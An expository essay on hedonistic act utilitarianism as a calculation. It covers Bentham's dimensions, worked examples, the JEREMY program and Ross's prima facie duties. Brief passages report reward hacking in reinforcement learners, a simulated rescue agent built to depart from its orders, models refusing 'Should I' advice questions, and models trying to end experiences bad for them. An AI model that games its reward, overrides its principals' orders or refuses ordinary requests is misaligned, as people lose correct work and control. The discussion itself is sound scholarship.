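# Hedonistic act utilitarianism as a calculation, and its extension to several weighted duties

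## What the calculation is and the terms it needs

Hedonistic act utilitarianism is the moral theory that an act is right when no available alternative has a greater expected balance of pleasure over displeasure, counting everyone affected equally. Jeremy Bentham gave it a classic statement in 1789, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick continued the utilitarian tradition in the next century. It is the easiest moral theory to write as a calculation because rightness depends on a single quantity. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) described a program, JEREMY, that carries out the calculation. With some changes, the same arithmetic fits theories that recognise several duties.

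Suppose Ana has a free evening and can either go to a friend's small party or stay home and help her younger brother prepare for an exam the next morning. The party would be fun for her and would please the host. Helping would be dull for her, but her brother is anxious, and an hour or two of company would probably calm him. To decide by calculation, Ana needs one number for each option, and then she picks the option with the larger number. Nearly all the difficulty is in getting the numbers.

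### Acts, alternatives and what counts as good

An act here is something a particular person could do on a particular occasion. Its alternatives are the other things that person could do instead, where doing one rules out the rest. Staying at home is an alternative to going to a party, but wearing a blue shirt is not, because the person could wear one to the party.

Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, describes an agent who can perform any of seven acts, A1 to A7, each of which would result in a world, W(A1) to W(A7). If one world has more total well-being than any other, the act leading to it is obligatory and every other act is wrong. If several worlds tie for the most, the agent must choose one of the acts that lead to them, and any of those is right. The comparison covers only the agent's own options, so Ana does not have to produce the best world imaginable. But she does have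 to consider all her options. If she could help for an hour and arrive at the party late, that third act might produce more well-being than either of the others.

The calculation counts pleasure and displeasure because it assumes hedonism about value, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only displeasure is bad in itself. "In itself" excludes any value a thing has because of its effects. On this view, a good exam result matters only through the pleasure it brings and the displeasure it prevents. "Displeasure" is a better word than "pain" because it clearly covers boredom and worry as well as toothache. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes this claim about value from psychological hedonism, the claim that only pleasure and pain ever motivate people. Bentham asserted both in the opening sentences of his book. The calculation requires only the claim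 about value, so the sum is the same even if Ana helps her brother purely out of loyalty.

Act utilitarianism, as Eggleston defines it, makes an act right exactly when nothing else the agent could have done would have produced more total well-being. Hedonism supplies the account of well-being that this definition leaves open. The word "act" distinguishes the theory from rule utilitarianism, on which an act is right if it conforms to the system of rules whose general acceptance would produce the most well-being. An act utilitarian judges what Ana does that evening by its effects, not by what would follow if everyone adopted a rule about brothers and exams. The theory is older than the term "act utilitarianism", which Eggleston traces to 1959, after rule utilitarianism had emerged as a well-defined rival.

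Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* describes the quantity to be maximised as the greatest possible surplus of pleasure over pain, with each amount of pain cancelling an equal amount of pleasure. This surplus, or net pleasure, is total expected pleasure minus total expected displeasure, over all persons affected. The better act may benefit fewer people, so the slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" misdescribes the quantity. For example, giving six units of pleasure to each of two people yields 12 units, and is better than giving one unit to each of ten people, which yields 10.

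### Whose pleasure, and how likely

Impartiality means that a unit of pleasure counts the same whoever has it. Ana may not give extra weight to her own fun because it is hers, or to her brother's relief because he is her brother. Mill credited Bentham with the formula "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Eggleston, following the Bentham scholar Philip Schofield, traces it to a similar remark in Bentham's writings on judicial evidence. Sidgwick extended "everybody" to every being capable of pleasure and pain, including animals and future generations, and reported that Bentham and Mill did the same. People who count equally can still end up with unequal shares. If the host's disappointment is small and the brother's relief is large, the host loses out.

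Ana does not know whether her help will work, so the calculation uses expected value. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If there is a 0.8 chance that her help brings her brother 10 units of relief, and a 0.2 chance that it flusters him and leaves him 5 units worse off, the expected value for him is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5, or 7. This is an average weighted by probability, and neither outcome is worth exactly 7 units.

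Utilitarians disagree about whether rightness depends on this expected figure or on what actually happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, reasonably believing that it will help, but the bus crashes in a freak accident that kills the teenager. Her act was right if likely consequences determine rightness but wrong if actual consequences do, though a defender of the second view can add that she deserves no blame. Sidgwick's wording supports both views. He defined objectively right conduct by the happiness it will produce, but when he described the method of utilitarianism he had the agent compare foreseeable and probable results. Anderson and colleagues include likelihood in the definition itself, so theirs is the version that someone can compute before acting.

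### Bentham's seven dimensions

The examples so far have helped themselves to "units" of pleasure. Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, spent his fourth chapter on what determines how much a pleasure or pain is worth. He named seven circumstances:

- **Intensity** is how strong the feeling is. Dread of an exam is stronger than a host's mild disappointment.
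- **Duration** is how long it lasts.
- **Certainty** is how likely it is to occur at all.
- **Nearness**, which Bentham called propinquity, is how soon it will come. The party is tonight, while the exam result may be weeks away.
- **Fecundity** is the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow, pleasures after a pleasure or pains after a pain. A party at which Ana makes a lasting friend is fecund.
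- **Purity** is the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not follow. A late night with a headache after it is an impure pleasure.
- **Extent** is the number of people affected.

These seven work in different ways. Intensity, duration, certainty and nearness belong to a single feeling in a single person. Bentham wrote that fecundity and purity are strictly properties of the act that produces the feeling. This matters because, under his instructions, later pleasures and pains enter the sum as items with their own values. Ana's headache is already in the sum as a pain, so reducing the value of the party's pleasure for impurity would count the headache twice. Extent comes in when the calculation covers more than one person, which requires doing the same sum for each person and combining the results.

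Lander University's *The Hedonistic Calculus*, a set of teaching notes, multiplies a single pleasure's intensity by its duration to get its magnitude, then multiplies that magnitude by the pleasure's probability to get its expected value. A pleasure of intensity 4 that lasts three hours and has a 0.5 chance of occurring has an expected value of 4 × 3 × 0.5, or 6 units.

Nearness is the hardest term on the list to justify. The Lander notes suggest estimating it from a person's attitude to delayed money, and report that one student was indifferent between a dollar in a week, 110 dollars in a year and 12,000 dollars in twenty years. Few people would want to discount a brother's happiness at that rate. Sidgwick thought that when a person lives cannot affect the value of their happiness, though effects on later people are less certain. If he was right, and the same holds for delays within one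 life, nearness adds nothing to a formula that already includes certainty.

Bentham thought his calculation resembled what people already do. He pointed out that they value a piece of land by how long they will hold it, how sure they are of getting it and how soon it will be theirs. They leave out the intensity of the pleasure it will bring because that depends on how each owner uses the land.

### Order and size

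This arithmetic needs a cardinal scale, which shows the sizes of the differences between options as well as their order. On such a scale, a step from 1 to 3 is twice a step from 1 to 2. An ordinal scale shows only the order. If Ana prefers the party to a film and the film to an evening of revision, she can write 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1 on an ordinal scale, since both sets of numbers record the same ranking.

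Adding across people requires a cardinal scale. Without counting the host, suppose Ana prefers the party and her brother prefers the help. Their rankings alone don't show which option has the higher total. If the party is worth 3 units more to her and the help is worth 5 units more to him, helping wins by 2. This also assumes that one of his units equals one of hers, which may be false even if each of them has a cardinal scale.

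Multiplying intensity by duration also requires a zero that means "neither pleasant nor unpleasant". A mild pleasure of intensity 1 that lasts four hours has a product of 4, and a stronger one of intensity 3 that lasts one hour has a product of 3, so the mild pleasure ranks higher. Lowering every intensity by one preserves the differences between them, but the products become 0 and 2, which reverses the order. The Lander notes are imprecise here. They treat cardinal measurement as the main problem for the calculus, then propose an "ordinal" scale from 0 to 10 for intensity, even though a merely ordinal scale does not allow the multiplication that follows.

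Sidgwick explicitly assumed that every pleasure and pain has a positive, negative or zero quantity, which people can know to some extent and weigh at least roughly against any other. Without that assumption, he thought, trying to maximize the sum would be "a mathematical absurdity".

### A standard for acts and a way of choosing them

A criterion of rightness is an account of what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is the method an agent should use when choosing. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that critics who attack the theory as too difficult to apply confuse the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of consequentialism compares the distinction to golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball's flight but a golfer does not calculate forces before a shot. Similarly, total return is what makes an investment good, but buying an index fund may be a better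 way to choose than trying to forecast returns.

Utilitarians have long made this distinction. Bentham wrote that people should not be expected to go through his seven-part account strictly before every moral judgment, but that they could keep it in view, and their reasoning would be more exact the closer it came. Sidgwick made a similar point about motives in the chapter of the *Methods* on the meaning of utilitarianism. He argued that the end that supplies the criterion need not be the end at which people consciously aim, and that if motives other than universal benevolence produce more happiness, utilitarians should prefer them. Eggleston describes a modern form of the view, on which the best procedure for a given person is whichever one would produce the most well-being if that person had it and used it. He thinks that for most people this is probably some version of ordinary morality,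 with considerable weight on honesty, promises and friendship.

So Ana could accept the utilitarian criterion without ever calculating net pleasure. She might be someone who helps her family when they need it. By contrast, a program that computes the net pleasure of each act and reports the act with the most uses the theory as a procedure. An objection to this use is not necessarily an objection to the theory as a criterion.

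### Duties that can give way

Suppose Ana had promised the host she would come. For a hedonistic act utilitarian, the promise matters only through its effects, such as the host's disappointment. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross thought that this misdescribed how people reason. He held that there are several basic duties, among them keeping promises and doing good to others, and called them prima facie duties. A prima facie duty is an obligation that holds unless a stronger one overrides it. For example, Ross would think himself justified in breaking a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose if doing so would prevent a serious accident. The promise still counts against breaking the appointment, but relieving distress is, in those circumstances, "more of a duty". What a person ought to do all things considered is that person's duty proper.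 Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests a first impression that may prove illusory, whereas he meant a real feature of the situation. Many philosophers now say "pro tanto" instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), one influential though disputed reading takes a prima facie duty to be a moral reason for or against an act, to be weighed against other reasons. Weighing is the part of Ross's view closest to arithmetic, though he himself relied on studying the situation and forming a considered opinion.

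### Four tests for a theory of action

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher who taught at the University of Connecticut, are married (Buckley and Eckhardt, 2010, *The ethical robot*). Chris Armen was teaching mathematics and computer science at Amherst College when he published with them. All three wanted to keep increasingly autonomous machines from doing harm, and to find a decision procedure for an ethical theory with several duties that may conflict. They also hoped that programming a moral theory would force philosophers to make it more precise.

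They confined themselves to theories about which acts to perform, as opposed to theories about what sort of person to be. A good theory of this kind, they proposed, should pass four tests, which they took from an earlier essay by Susan Anderson:

- **Consistency.** The theory never makes the same act, in the same circumstances, both right and wrong. "Always keep promises and always relieve distress" fails as soon as Ana's promise and her brother's worry collide.
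- **Completeness.** It gives an answer in any moral dilemma that might come up. "Never lie" is no help to Ana, since neither of her options involves a lie.
- **Practicality.** People can actually follow it. "Do what an all-knowing observer would choose" fails, because nobody can consult one.
- **Agreement with intuition.** Its verdicts match the intuitions of expert ethicists.

The last test excludes rules that pass the others. "Always take the cheaper option, and either one if the prices are equal" is consistent, covers every case and is easy to follow, but hardly anyone would call it a moral theory. Choosing ethicists as the standard also determines whose judgments a program has to reproduce.

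To find the right act, hedonistic act utilitarians add up the pleasure each act is expected to bring everyone affected, subtract the expected displeasure, and choose the act with the greatest net pleasure. Defenders of a weighted sum score each act on several duties, multiply each score by a weight for how much that duty counts, and choose the act with the highest total. The Andersons and Armen built a medical ethics adviser, MedEthEx, that learns a rule for which act is preferable when duties conflict. It learns this rule from cases that ethicists have already judged, rather than using fixed weights.

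## Summing pleasure and displeasure over everyone affected

Ana's friend, the host, also has to decide whether to end the party at ten or let it run late. A neighbour on the other side of the wall would like to sleep. The host can quickly add up everyone's pleasure and displeasure under each option. Why the total should settle a moral question is less obvious, and the theory's defenders have given different answers.

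### Why let a total decide?

Bentham started from the claim that it is better to feel pleasure than pain. He did not try to prove it, because he thought a chain of proofs has to start somewhere (quoted in Warke, 2000, *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism*). Few people reject this claim. The disputed claims are that nothing besides pleasure is good in itself, and that pleasures in different people add up to a total worth increasing.

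Sidgwick defended adding up everyone's pleasure and displeasure with two principles he thought self-evident on reflection. The first is that, from an impartial standpoint, one person's good matters no more than another's. The second is that a reasonable person aims at good in general, not just at some part of it. If pleasure is the good, the host should care about an hour of the neighbour's misery as much as about an equally bad hour of their own. He also argued from ordinary morality. Rules about promises and truthfulness are vague in some cases and conflict in others, and he observed that people then tend to ask which course would do the most good. If so, they already use the utilitarian standard when the rules don't settle what to do.

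In *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Smart argues for the theory and Williams argues against it. J. J. C. Smart wanted to present Sidgwick "in a modern dress", without the claim that reflection reveals moral truths. He appealed instead to the sentiment of generalized benevolence, the disposition to seek happiness for all mankind or perhaps for all sentient beings. He thought that any group worth discussing ethics with has some of it. He used this sentiment to argue against moral systems containing duties that do not depend on consequences. He argued that there must be possible cases in which following such duties leads to avoidable misery, and that a defender of the system has to explain why the rule matters more than the misery. Ross's duty to keep promises seemed to Smart too much like a social convention to be a basic principle.

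Smart admitted that this argument persuades only people who share the sentiment, and that Ross could reply that his duties are true whether or not they serve human happiness. Smart also found it harder to argue against someone who keeps the utilitarian principle and adds a principle of fair distribution.

Smart had a reply to people who would rather follow good rules than calculate. If breaking a rule would do more good in a certain kind of case, a better rule would include an exception for it. No list of exceptions can cover every unforeseen case, so he thought the only fully adequate rule would be "maximize probable benefit".

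Tännsjö (1998), in *Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, defends the theory by asking which general principle best explains the judgements about particular cases that people would keep after careful reflection. He believes that hedonistic utilitarianism does, but he claims to show only that it explains them well, and he says neither side has a knock-down argument. One of his examples is John Rawls's principle that social and economic inequalities should benefit the worst-off as much as possible. Utilitarians can usually agree, since a sum of money does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The two views differ over people so ill or disabled that large resources would barely improve their lives, but Tännsjö points out that Rawls did not apply his principle to them. The example shows that summing pleasure and displeasure can account for much of what people call fairness. It is weaker evidence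 that the sum is right about the exceptional cases, because Rawls set those cases aside rather than accepting the utilitarian answer to them.

All of this would support adding up whatever is good, but utilitarians disagree about what is good. Smart compared two of their views using algebra, which he called a very rough analogy. In it, x stands for how pleasant an experience is, and y and z stand for its other qualities. For Mill, who ranked some pleasures as higher than others, the value behaves like x × y × z, so an experience with no pleasantness is worth nothing. For G. E. Moore, who thought that knowledge is good even when nobody enjoys it, the value behaves more like (x + 1) × y × z. If x is 0, y is 2 and z is 3, Mill's product is 0 and Moore's is 6. A follower of Bentham needs only x, and so has much less data to collect.

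### Bentham's instructions

After listing the circumstances that give a pleasure its value, Bentham explained in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* how to estimate the overall tendency of an act. In outline:

1. Begin with one of the people whom the act seems to affect most directly.
2. Estimate the value of each pleasure and each pain that the act first produces in that person.
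3. Do the same for the pleasures and pains that come afterwards.
4. Add up the pleasures, add up the pains, and take the balance. This gives the act's good or bad tendency for that person.
5. Repeat the process for everyone else whose interests the act concerns.
6. Add together the balances of the people for whom the act is good on the whole, do the same for those for whom it is bad, and compare the two sums.

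Pooling every pleasure and pain from the start would give the same total, but working person by person keeps the neighbour's loss visible until the last step.

These instructions test one act at a time. If the final balance is on the side of pleasure, the act has a good tendency. *Breaking Bad News in the Era of Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Medicine* (2022) applies this test to what to disclose to patients. It gives a tentative score under each of Bentham's headings and checks whether the balance is above or below zero. But under act utilitarianism, an act with a balance above zero is still wrong if some alternative would have had a higher one, so the host needs two totals.

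### Did Bentham mean a plain sum?

Warke argues that Bentham never saw happiness as a sum of pleasures, a view that critics have attributed to him and called oversimplified. On Warke's reading, happiness for Bentham was a vector, an ordered list of numbers with a separate entry for each kind of pleasure and pain. To get a single figure from the list, each person has to weight the entries, and different people weight them differently.

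One part of the calculation, which Warke calls the dose, is how long a pleasure or pain will last, reduced for uncertainty and for remoteness in time. Bentham thought a dose could be stated exactly, and proposed the market rate of interest as the discount for delay. The other part is how intensely a given person responds, and Bentham wrote in 1822 that intensity was "not susceptible of precise expression".

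In Warke's example, two friends, Ben and Geri, are choosing between an exhibition of Robert Mapplethorpe's photographs, some of which religious authorities have condemned, and a smaller exhibition of Ansel Adams's.

| | Pleasure of the eye | Pleasure of friendship | Pain of impiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, Mapplethorpe | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| Dose, Adams | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben's weights | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
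| Geri's weights | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Without weights, Adams scores 12 and Mapplethorpe 10, whoever is going. With weights, Ben gets 9 from Adams and 6.8 from Mapplethorpe, while Geri, who does not mind impiety at all, gets 6 from Adams and 7.2 from Mapplethorpe. Together they get 15 from Adams and 14 from Mapplethorpe, so Adams is the right joint choice. A city council choosing for a population of Bens and Geris should pick Adams if more than about 35 per cent of the people are Bens, and Mapplethorpe if fewer are.

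Once every weight is a definite number, this procedure still gives each act one total. Warke's reading has more bearing on where the numbers come from. Intensity belongs to a person's response, so nobody can score a photograph or a party without knowing who will experience it. If people cannot state their weights exactly, the totals will also be inexact, and in some pairs of acts neither will be clearly better. Warke thinks Bentham accepted this and never promised a fine-grained answer.

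The result in this example depends on how the weights are scaled. To make each person count for one, Warke scales each person's weights to add up to 1, with pains as negative numbers. Ben's dislike of impiety has a negative weight, so his pleasures get larger weights to compensate. If each person's weights added up to 1 ignoring minus signs, Ben's would all be halved and Mapplethorpe would win by 10.6 to 10.5. Counting people equally can mean more than one thing, which is part of the wider problem of comparing pleasure between people.

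### The formula and the program

The Andersons wrote out the sum in 2007 as a formula:

Total net pleasure of an act = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), over each person affected

The sign Σ means "add up". Intensity might run from 2 for great pleasure to −2 for great displeasure, and duration might be in days. A machine would compute the total for every available act and choose the act with the largest total. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a survey of ethical principles that programmers could use, still gives this as the way to apply the theory, and credits the method to a 2004 paper by the Andersons and Armen.

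Four of Bentham's seven circumstances clearly appear in the formula: intensity, duration, certainty and extent, which enters through the sum over everyone affected. Later pleasures and pains can be added as further terms. The formula has no term for nearness, so a pleasure next year counts as much as an equally probable one tonight.

Anderson and colleagues describe a still simpler program, JEREMY. The user describes an act, names a person it affects, and rates the effect on that person as very pleasurable (scored as 2), somewhat pleasurable (1), neither (0), somewhat displeasurable (−1) or very displeasurable (−2). The user also rates the pleasure or displeasure as very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). The program multiplies the two scores for each person, adds the products for each act, and reports the act with the greatest net pleasure. If acts tie for the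 greatest, it reports them all, because they are equally right under the theory.

The program has no input for duration. A user could account for it by rating a long annoyance "very displeasurable", but the scale stops at −2 however long the annoyance lasts. With five levels and three likelihoods, a person's contribution can take only 13 values, from −1.6 to 1.6. Tännsjö, by contrast, thinks the sum should reflect differences in well-being too small for the person to notice.

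JEREMY also takes only one level of pleasure or displeasure and one likelihood for each person. Ana's help had a 0.8 chance of calming her brother and a 0.2 chance of flustering him, and the program has no obvious way to record both.

### The late party

Suppose the host uses JEREMY to choose between letting the party run late (Act A) and ending it at ten (Act B). The host thinks a late party is very likely to be very pleasurable for the host and somewhat pleasurable for a guest, and somewhat likely to be very displeasurable for the neighbour. An early finish is very likely to be somewhat pleasurable for the host, is somewhat likely to be somewhat pleasurable for the guest, and would not affect the neighbour. The last two columns add durations, which JEREMY leaves out: four hours for the host and the guest, and six for the neighbour, who has trouble getting back to sleep.

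| | A, no duration | B, no duration | A, with duration | B, with duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1.6 × 4 = 6.4 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |
| Guest | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 |
| Neighbour | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 × 6 = −6.0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 5.2 |

JEREMY would recommend that the host let the party run late, which scores 1.4 against 1.3 for ending at ten. Under the full formula, ending at ten scores higher, at 5.2 to 3.6.

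Intensity helps A most. The host's pleasure is twice as great if the party runs late, which puts A ahead by 0.8 on that row alone. Probability adds another 0.3 from the guest, who is more likely to enjoy a late party, and halves the neighbour's displeasure from 2 to 1, because the neighbour may sleep through the noise. If the host had called the disturbance "very likely", A's total would have fallen to 0.8 and A would have lost.

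A's lead of 0.1 is smaller than any step the program allows, so changing any one answer by a single step in B's favour reverses the result. JEREMY still reports A as the winner, and a host who read only the verdict would not know how close it was.

Duration changes the verdict only because it differs between people. If everyone's feelings lasted four hours, every entry would be four times as large and A would still have the higher total, 5.6 to 5.2. The two acts tie when the neighbour's displeasure lasts 4.4 hours, and beyond that B is better. The figures may overstate B's total, since a party that ends at ten may give less than four hours of pleasure. But B keeps its lead as long as the host and the guest get about two hours and fifty minutes of pleasure from it. Tännsjö would object to measuring duration by the clock, because he holds that subjective time matters instead. Six hours spent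 awake in bed may feel longer than they are.

Extent, the number of people affected, enters the calculation as the number of rows. In the version without durations, another guest like the first would add 0.8 to A and 0.5 to B, a gain of 0.3 for A over B. Another neighbour like the first would subtract 1 from A, so it would take four more guests to make up for one more neighbour.

### Could a machine do it better?

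Anderson and colleagues concluded that machines can follow hedonistic act utilitarianism as well as people can, and perhaps better, given the same data. People tend to guess which act has the best results instead of calculating it, and they favour themselves and those close to them. They also overlook options, and an adviser program could prompt them to think of more. The Andersons later added that machines are faster, which would help when a president or the head of a large corporation makes a decision affecting many people.

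These are advantages of an ideal system, as the three of them said. JEREMY's arithmetic is impartial, but the user supplies the estimates. A host who thinks the neighbour is fussing about nothing will enter "somewhat displeasurable", and A will score higher, 1.9 to 1.3. The program also compares only the acts that the user enters, so if the best plan is to turn the music off at ten and go on talking in the kitchen, the host has to think of it and enter it.

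An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites this work and makes a similar case for consequentialist theories in general, arguing that a machine would compute utility more reliably and impartially than a person. That is plausible for the addition, but collecting the data is a separate task, which the Andersons themselves called a continuing challenge for artificial intelligence. They went beyond JEREMY because most ethicists think hedonistic act utilitarianism can allow violating one person's rights for the sake of a larger total.

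### Other designs built on the sum

Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, asked what the top-level instructions of a free-ranging robot should look like. Cloos (2005), in *The Utilibot Project*, proposed maximising human well-being as the answer for robots in the home. His paper and an early one by the Andersons and Armen both appear in the contents of a machine ethics symposium held by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2005).

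Utilibot would get its data from sensors, whereas JEREMY relies on a user to enter them. In the first version, one person would wear a monitor that reports heart rhythm, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. One network of probabilities would model that person's health, and another would model dangers in the house. A third would combine these two models with the robot's possible acts and assign a value to each outcome. The scale runs from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs, and a fever of 104°F might score −800. Before mopping the kitchen, the robot would estimate the chance that someone will walk in while the floor is wet, and count the risk of a fall against mopping now.

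JEREMY's single sum finds the best act at one moment, but the best result often depends on several decisions in a row, so Cloos's Utilibot has a planner that compares whole courses of action. Cloos treated utilitarianism as the criterion of rightness and decision theory as the procedure for choosing acts, which let him answer critics who said that no robot could know all the actual consequences of its acts.

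The version of Utilibot that Cloos worked out in detail measures the health of a single person. Utilibot 2.0 adds pleasure and pain, measured partly through a questionnaire, and Utilibot 3.0 adds a second person and game theory. Cloos only sketched these later versions, which come closest to Bentham's sum.

Majot and Yampolskiy, in *AI safety engineering through introduction of self-reference into felicific calculus*, considered Bentham's method a viable ethical system for artificial agents because it is already a kind of moral mathematics. To make the calculation easier, they proposed giving the machine synthetic pain, pleasure and empathy. This would complicate the sum if the machine really felt pleasure, because its pleasure would then count like anyone else's. Synthetic pleasure that was only a signal would give the machine some information about the total without adding to it.

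The single sum found defenders even after the Andersons moved on to several duties. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that people have one overriding duty, to satisfice expected welfare, and that machines have the same duties as people. To satisfice is to choose something good enough, which need not be the best. An act is good enough if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. Ending the party at ten meets that condition, but letting it run late does not, even on the figures that give the late party the larger total. The proposal therefore avoids some of the sacrifices a maximiser would accept, though it offers less help when every option makes somebody unhappy. Under the proposal, machines should begin with duties like Ross's and move to the single duty much later, because at first they will lack the time and information to do better.

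### Reward and pleasure

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that many machines already have something like hedonistic act utilitarianism in them, whether or not their designers intended it. Her argument is about reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a number, called the reward, after an action. By trial and error, it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that brings as much reward as possible in the long run. Roff compares reward to pleasure. The utilitarian and the program both evaluate an act by what it is likely to add to a future total, and both rely on a signal that is not itself moral.

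Roff thinks reward-maximising programs and utilitarians also go wrong in similar ways. Programs sometimes collect reward without doing what the designer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Roff finds this unsurprising because the instruction to maximise permits it. She likens it to plugging into Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people the best possible feelings while they did nothing else. A strict maximiser of pleasure should plug in. She also compares programs that damage things their reward leaves out to utilitarians who ignore rights.

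The comparison holds for maximising, but the program adds up its own rewards over time, while the formula for net pleasure adds across people. In that respect the program is closer to an egoist. Roff recognises part of this, noting that utilitarianism is not egoism and that a reinforcement learner has no moral feelings and need not be social at all. To make the program a utilitarian, a designer would have to define its reward as everyone's net pleasure. If a designer rewarded a party-planning program for each guest still there at midnight, the calculation would leave out the neighbour.

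A reward doesn't have to stand for pleasure either. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that numbers can represent any ethical system that ranks all possible histories of the world without cycles. A designer who wants a program never to lie can give low values to all histories in which it lies. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) separates happiness from reward by defining happiness as how much better things turn out than the agent expected, so an agent that always gets the large reward it expects is not especially happy. Reinforcement learning therefore shares Bentham's instruction to maximise a total, but does not itself supply his hedonism or his concern for everyone.

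### What became of these ideas by 2026

Researchers still write explicit sums into machines, though the sums are seldom about pleasure. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, built a simulated rescue vehicle that can depart from its orders for moral reasons. Their utilitarian version scores a situation as follows:

Utility = 100 × people rescued + 50 × people on board − 100 × people dead − hazard exposure − time

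In one illustration, the user tells the vehicle to rescue John, and on the way it comes near Sheila. The vehicle compares its present situation with the one just after picking her up. Having her on board adds 50, so if the detour subtracts, say, 12 for time and 3 for hazards, the score rises by 35 and the vehicle makes the detour. John's deadline then passes before the vehicle can reach him. His death would subtract 100, but the comparison omits it because it happens after the pick-up. The fault is in the procedure, which counts consequences only up to the next rescue. A criterion that counted all the consequences would have included John's death.

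Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, use a more general sum, with a welfare term for each individual and another for each pair of individuals who affect each other. They add these terms up over time, discounting the future. Without the terms for pairs, this is a sum over individuals, like the Andersons'. They treat ethical theories as strategies that suit different limits on time and computing power, and do not try to say which theory is true.

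Language models have made it possible to build a utilitarian adviser without a formula. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes two chatbots, one utilitarian and one duty-based, that researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare their effects on users' moral views. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to move a language model towards utilitarian answers to dilemmas. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a written constitution for a consequentialist agent. The constitution lists pleasure and the satisfaction of preferences among the things that count as good. It also allows several ways of combining people's welfare, including a total, an average and extra weight for the worse-off. The choice between them could change the answer to the host's question. In the version without durations, the party should end at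 ten if the neighbour's displeasure gets a little over 1.1 times its normal weight.

A utilitarian answer from a language model is poor evidence that the model has added anything up. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) gave four OpenAI models the trolley problem, in which turning a runaway trolley would kill one person instead of several. An earlier study had found that GPT-4o seldom gave the utilitarian answer. Himmelreich traced this to the model's tendency to refuse when asked for advice in the form "Should I...?". When he asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four models converged on the utilitarian answer. JEREMY's verdict, by contrast, depends on numbers that a user can check in full.

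Researchers now ask whether existing systems may already have the artificial pleasure that Majot and Yampolskiy wrote about. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that the answer depends on what pleasure is. If it is a kind of felt experience, AI agents built on language models probably have none, but if it consists in having the right attitude towards an experience, they may have some. A separate work, *AI Wellbeing: Measuring and Improving the Functional Pleasure and Pain of AIs*, looks at behaviour and reports that models treat some experiences as good for them and others as bad, with a measurable zero point in between, and that they try to end the bad ones when they can. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) studies such states because they predict how a model will act, for example after a user repeatedly rejects its work.

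Multiplying intensity by duration requires a zero point, so this research has produced part of what Bentham's method needs. It does not establish that the models feel anything, and until someone shows that they do, a hedonistic utilitarian has no firm basis for giving a model its own row beside the host, the guest and the neighbour.

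## Giving each duty its own weight

Suppose the host promised the neighbour that the party would stop at ten. JEREMY has no input for the promise itself. The host could enter the neighbour's annoyance as extra displeasure, and a hedonistic act utilitarian would consider that enough. Ross thought that the promise also counts apart from any good that comes of keeping it.

### Ross's seven duties

*What Makes Right Acts Right?* is a chapter of Ross's book *The Right and the Good*. His main opponents there were G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, who held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Ross objected that on this view the only thing about my neighbours that matters morally is that I can benefit them. People are also each other's debtors, friends, parents and promisers, and he thought that each of these relations creates a duty of its own. He suggested seven kinds of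 duty, without claiming that the list was complete or final:

1. Fidelity, or keeping promises. This includes implicit promises, such as the understanding that people in a conversation will not lie.
2. Reparation, or making up for one's own past wrongs. A host whose last party ended with a broken fence owes the neighbour a repair.
3. Gratitude, or returning services. If the neighbour fed the host's cat all summer, the host has a special reason to help the neighbour.
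4. Justice, or preventing and correcting distributions of happiness that do not match what people merit.
5. Beneficence, or improving other people's condition in virtue, intelligence or pleasure.
6. Self-improvement, or improving one's own virtue or intelligence.
7. Non-maleficence, or not injuring others.

Ross kept non-maleficence separate from beneficence because he thought people recognise it as a distinct and stricter duty, even though anyone who injures a person also fails to do that person good. He wrote that it is generally not justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive, or to steal from one person to give alms to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later book *Foundations of Ethics* makes an exception for cases in which the good very substantially outweighs the evil.

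Ross then shortened the list to five basic duties, arguing that justice and self-improvement are both ways of producing good and so belong under beneficence. Some of the weighing now happens within beneficence, which aims at pleasure, virtue, knowledge and a just distribution of happiness. Someone still has to decide how much of one is worth how much of another.

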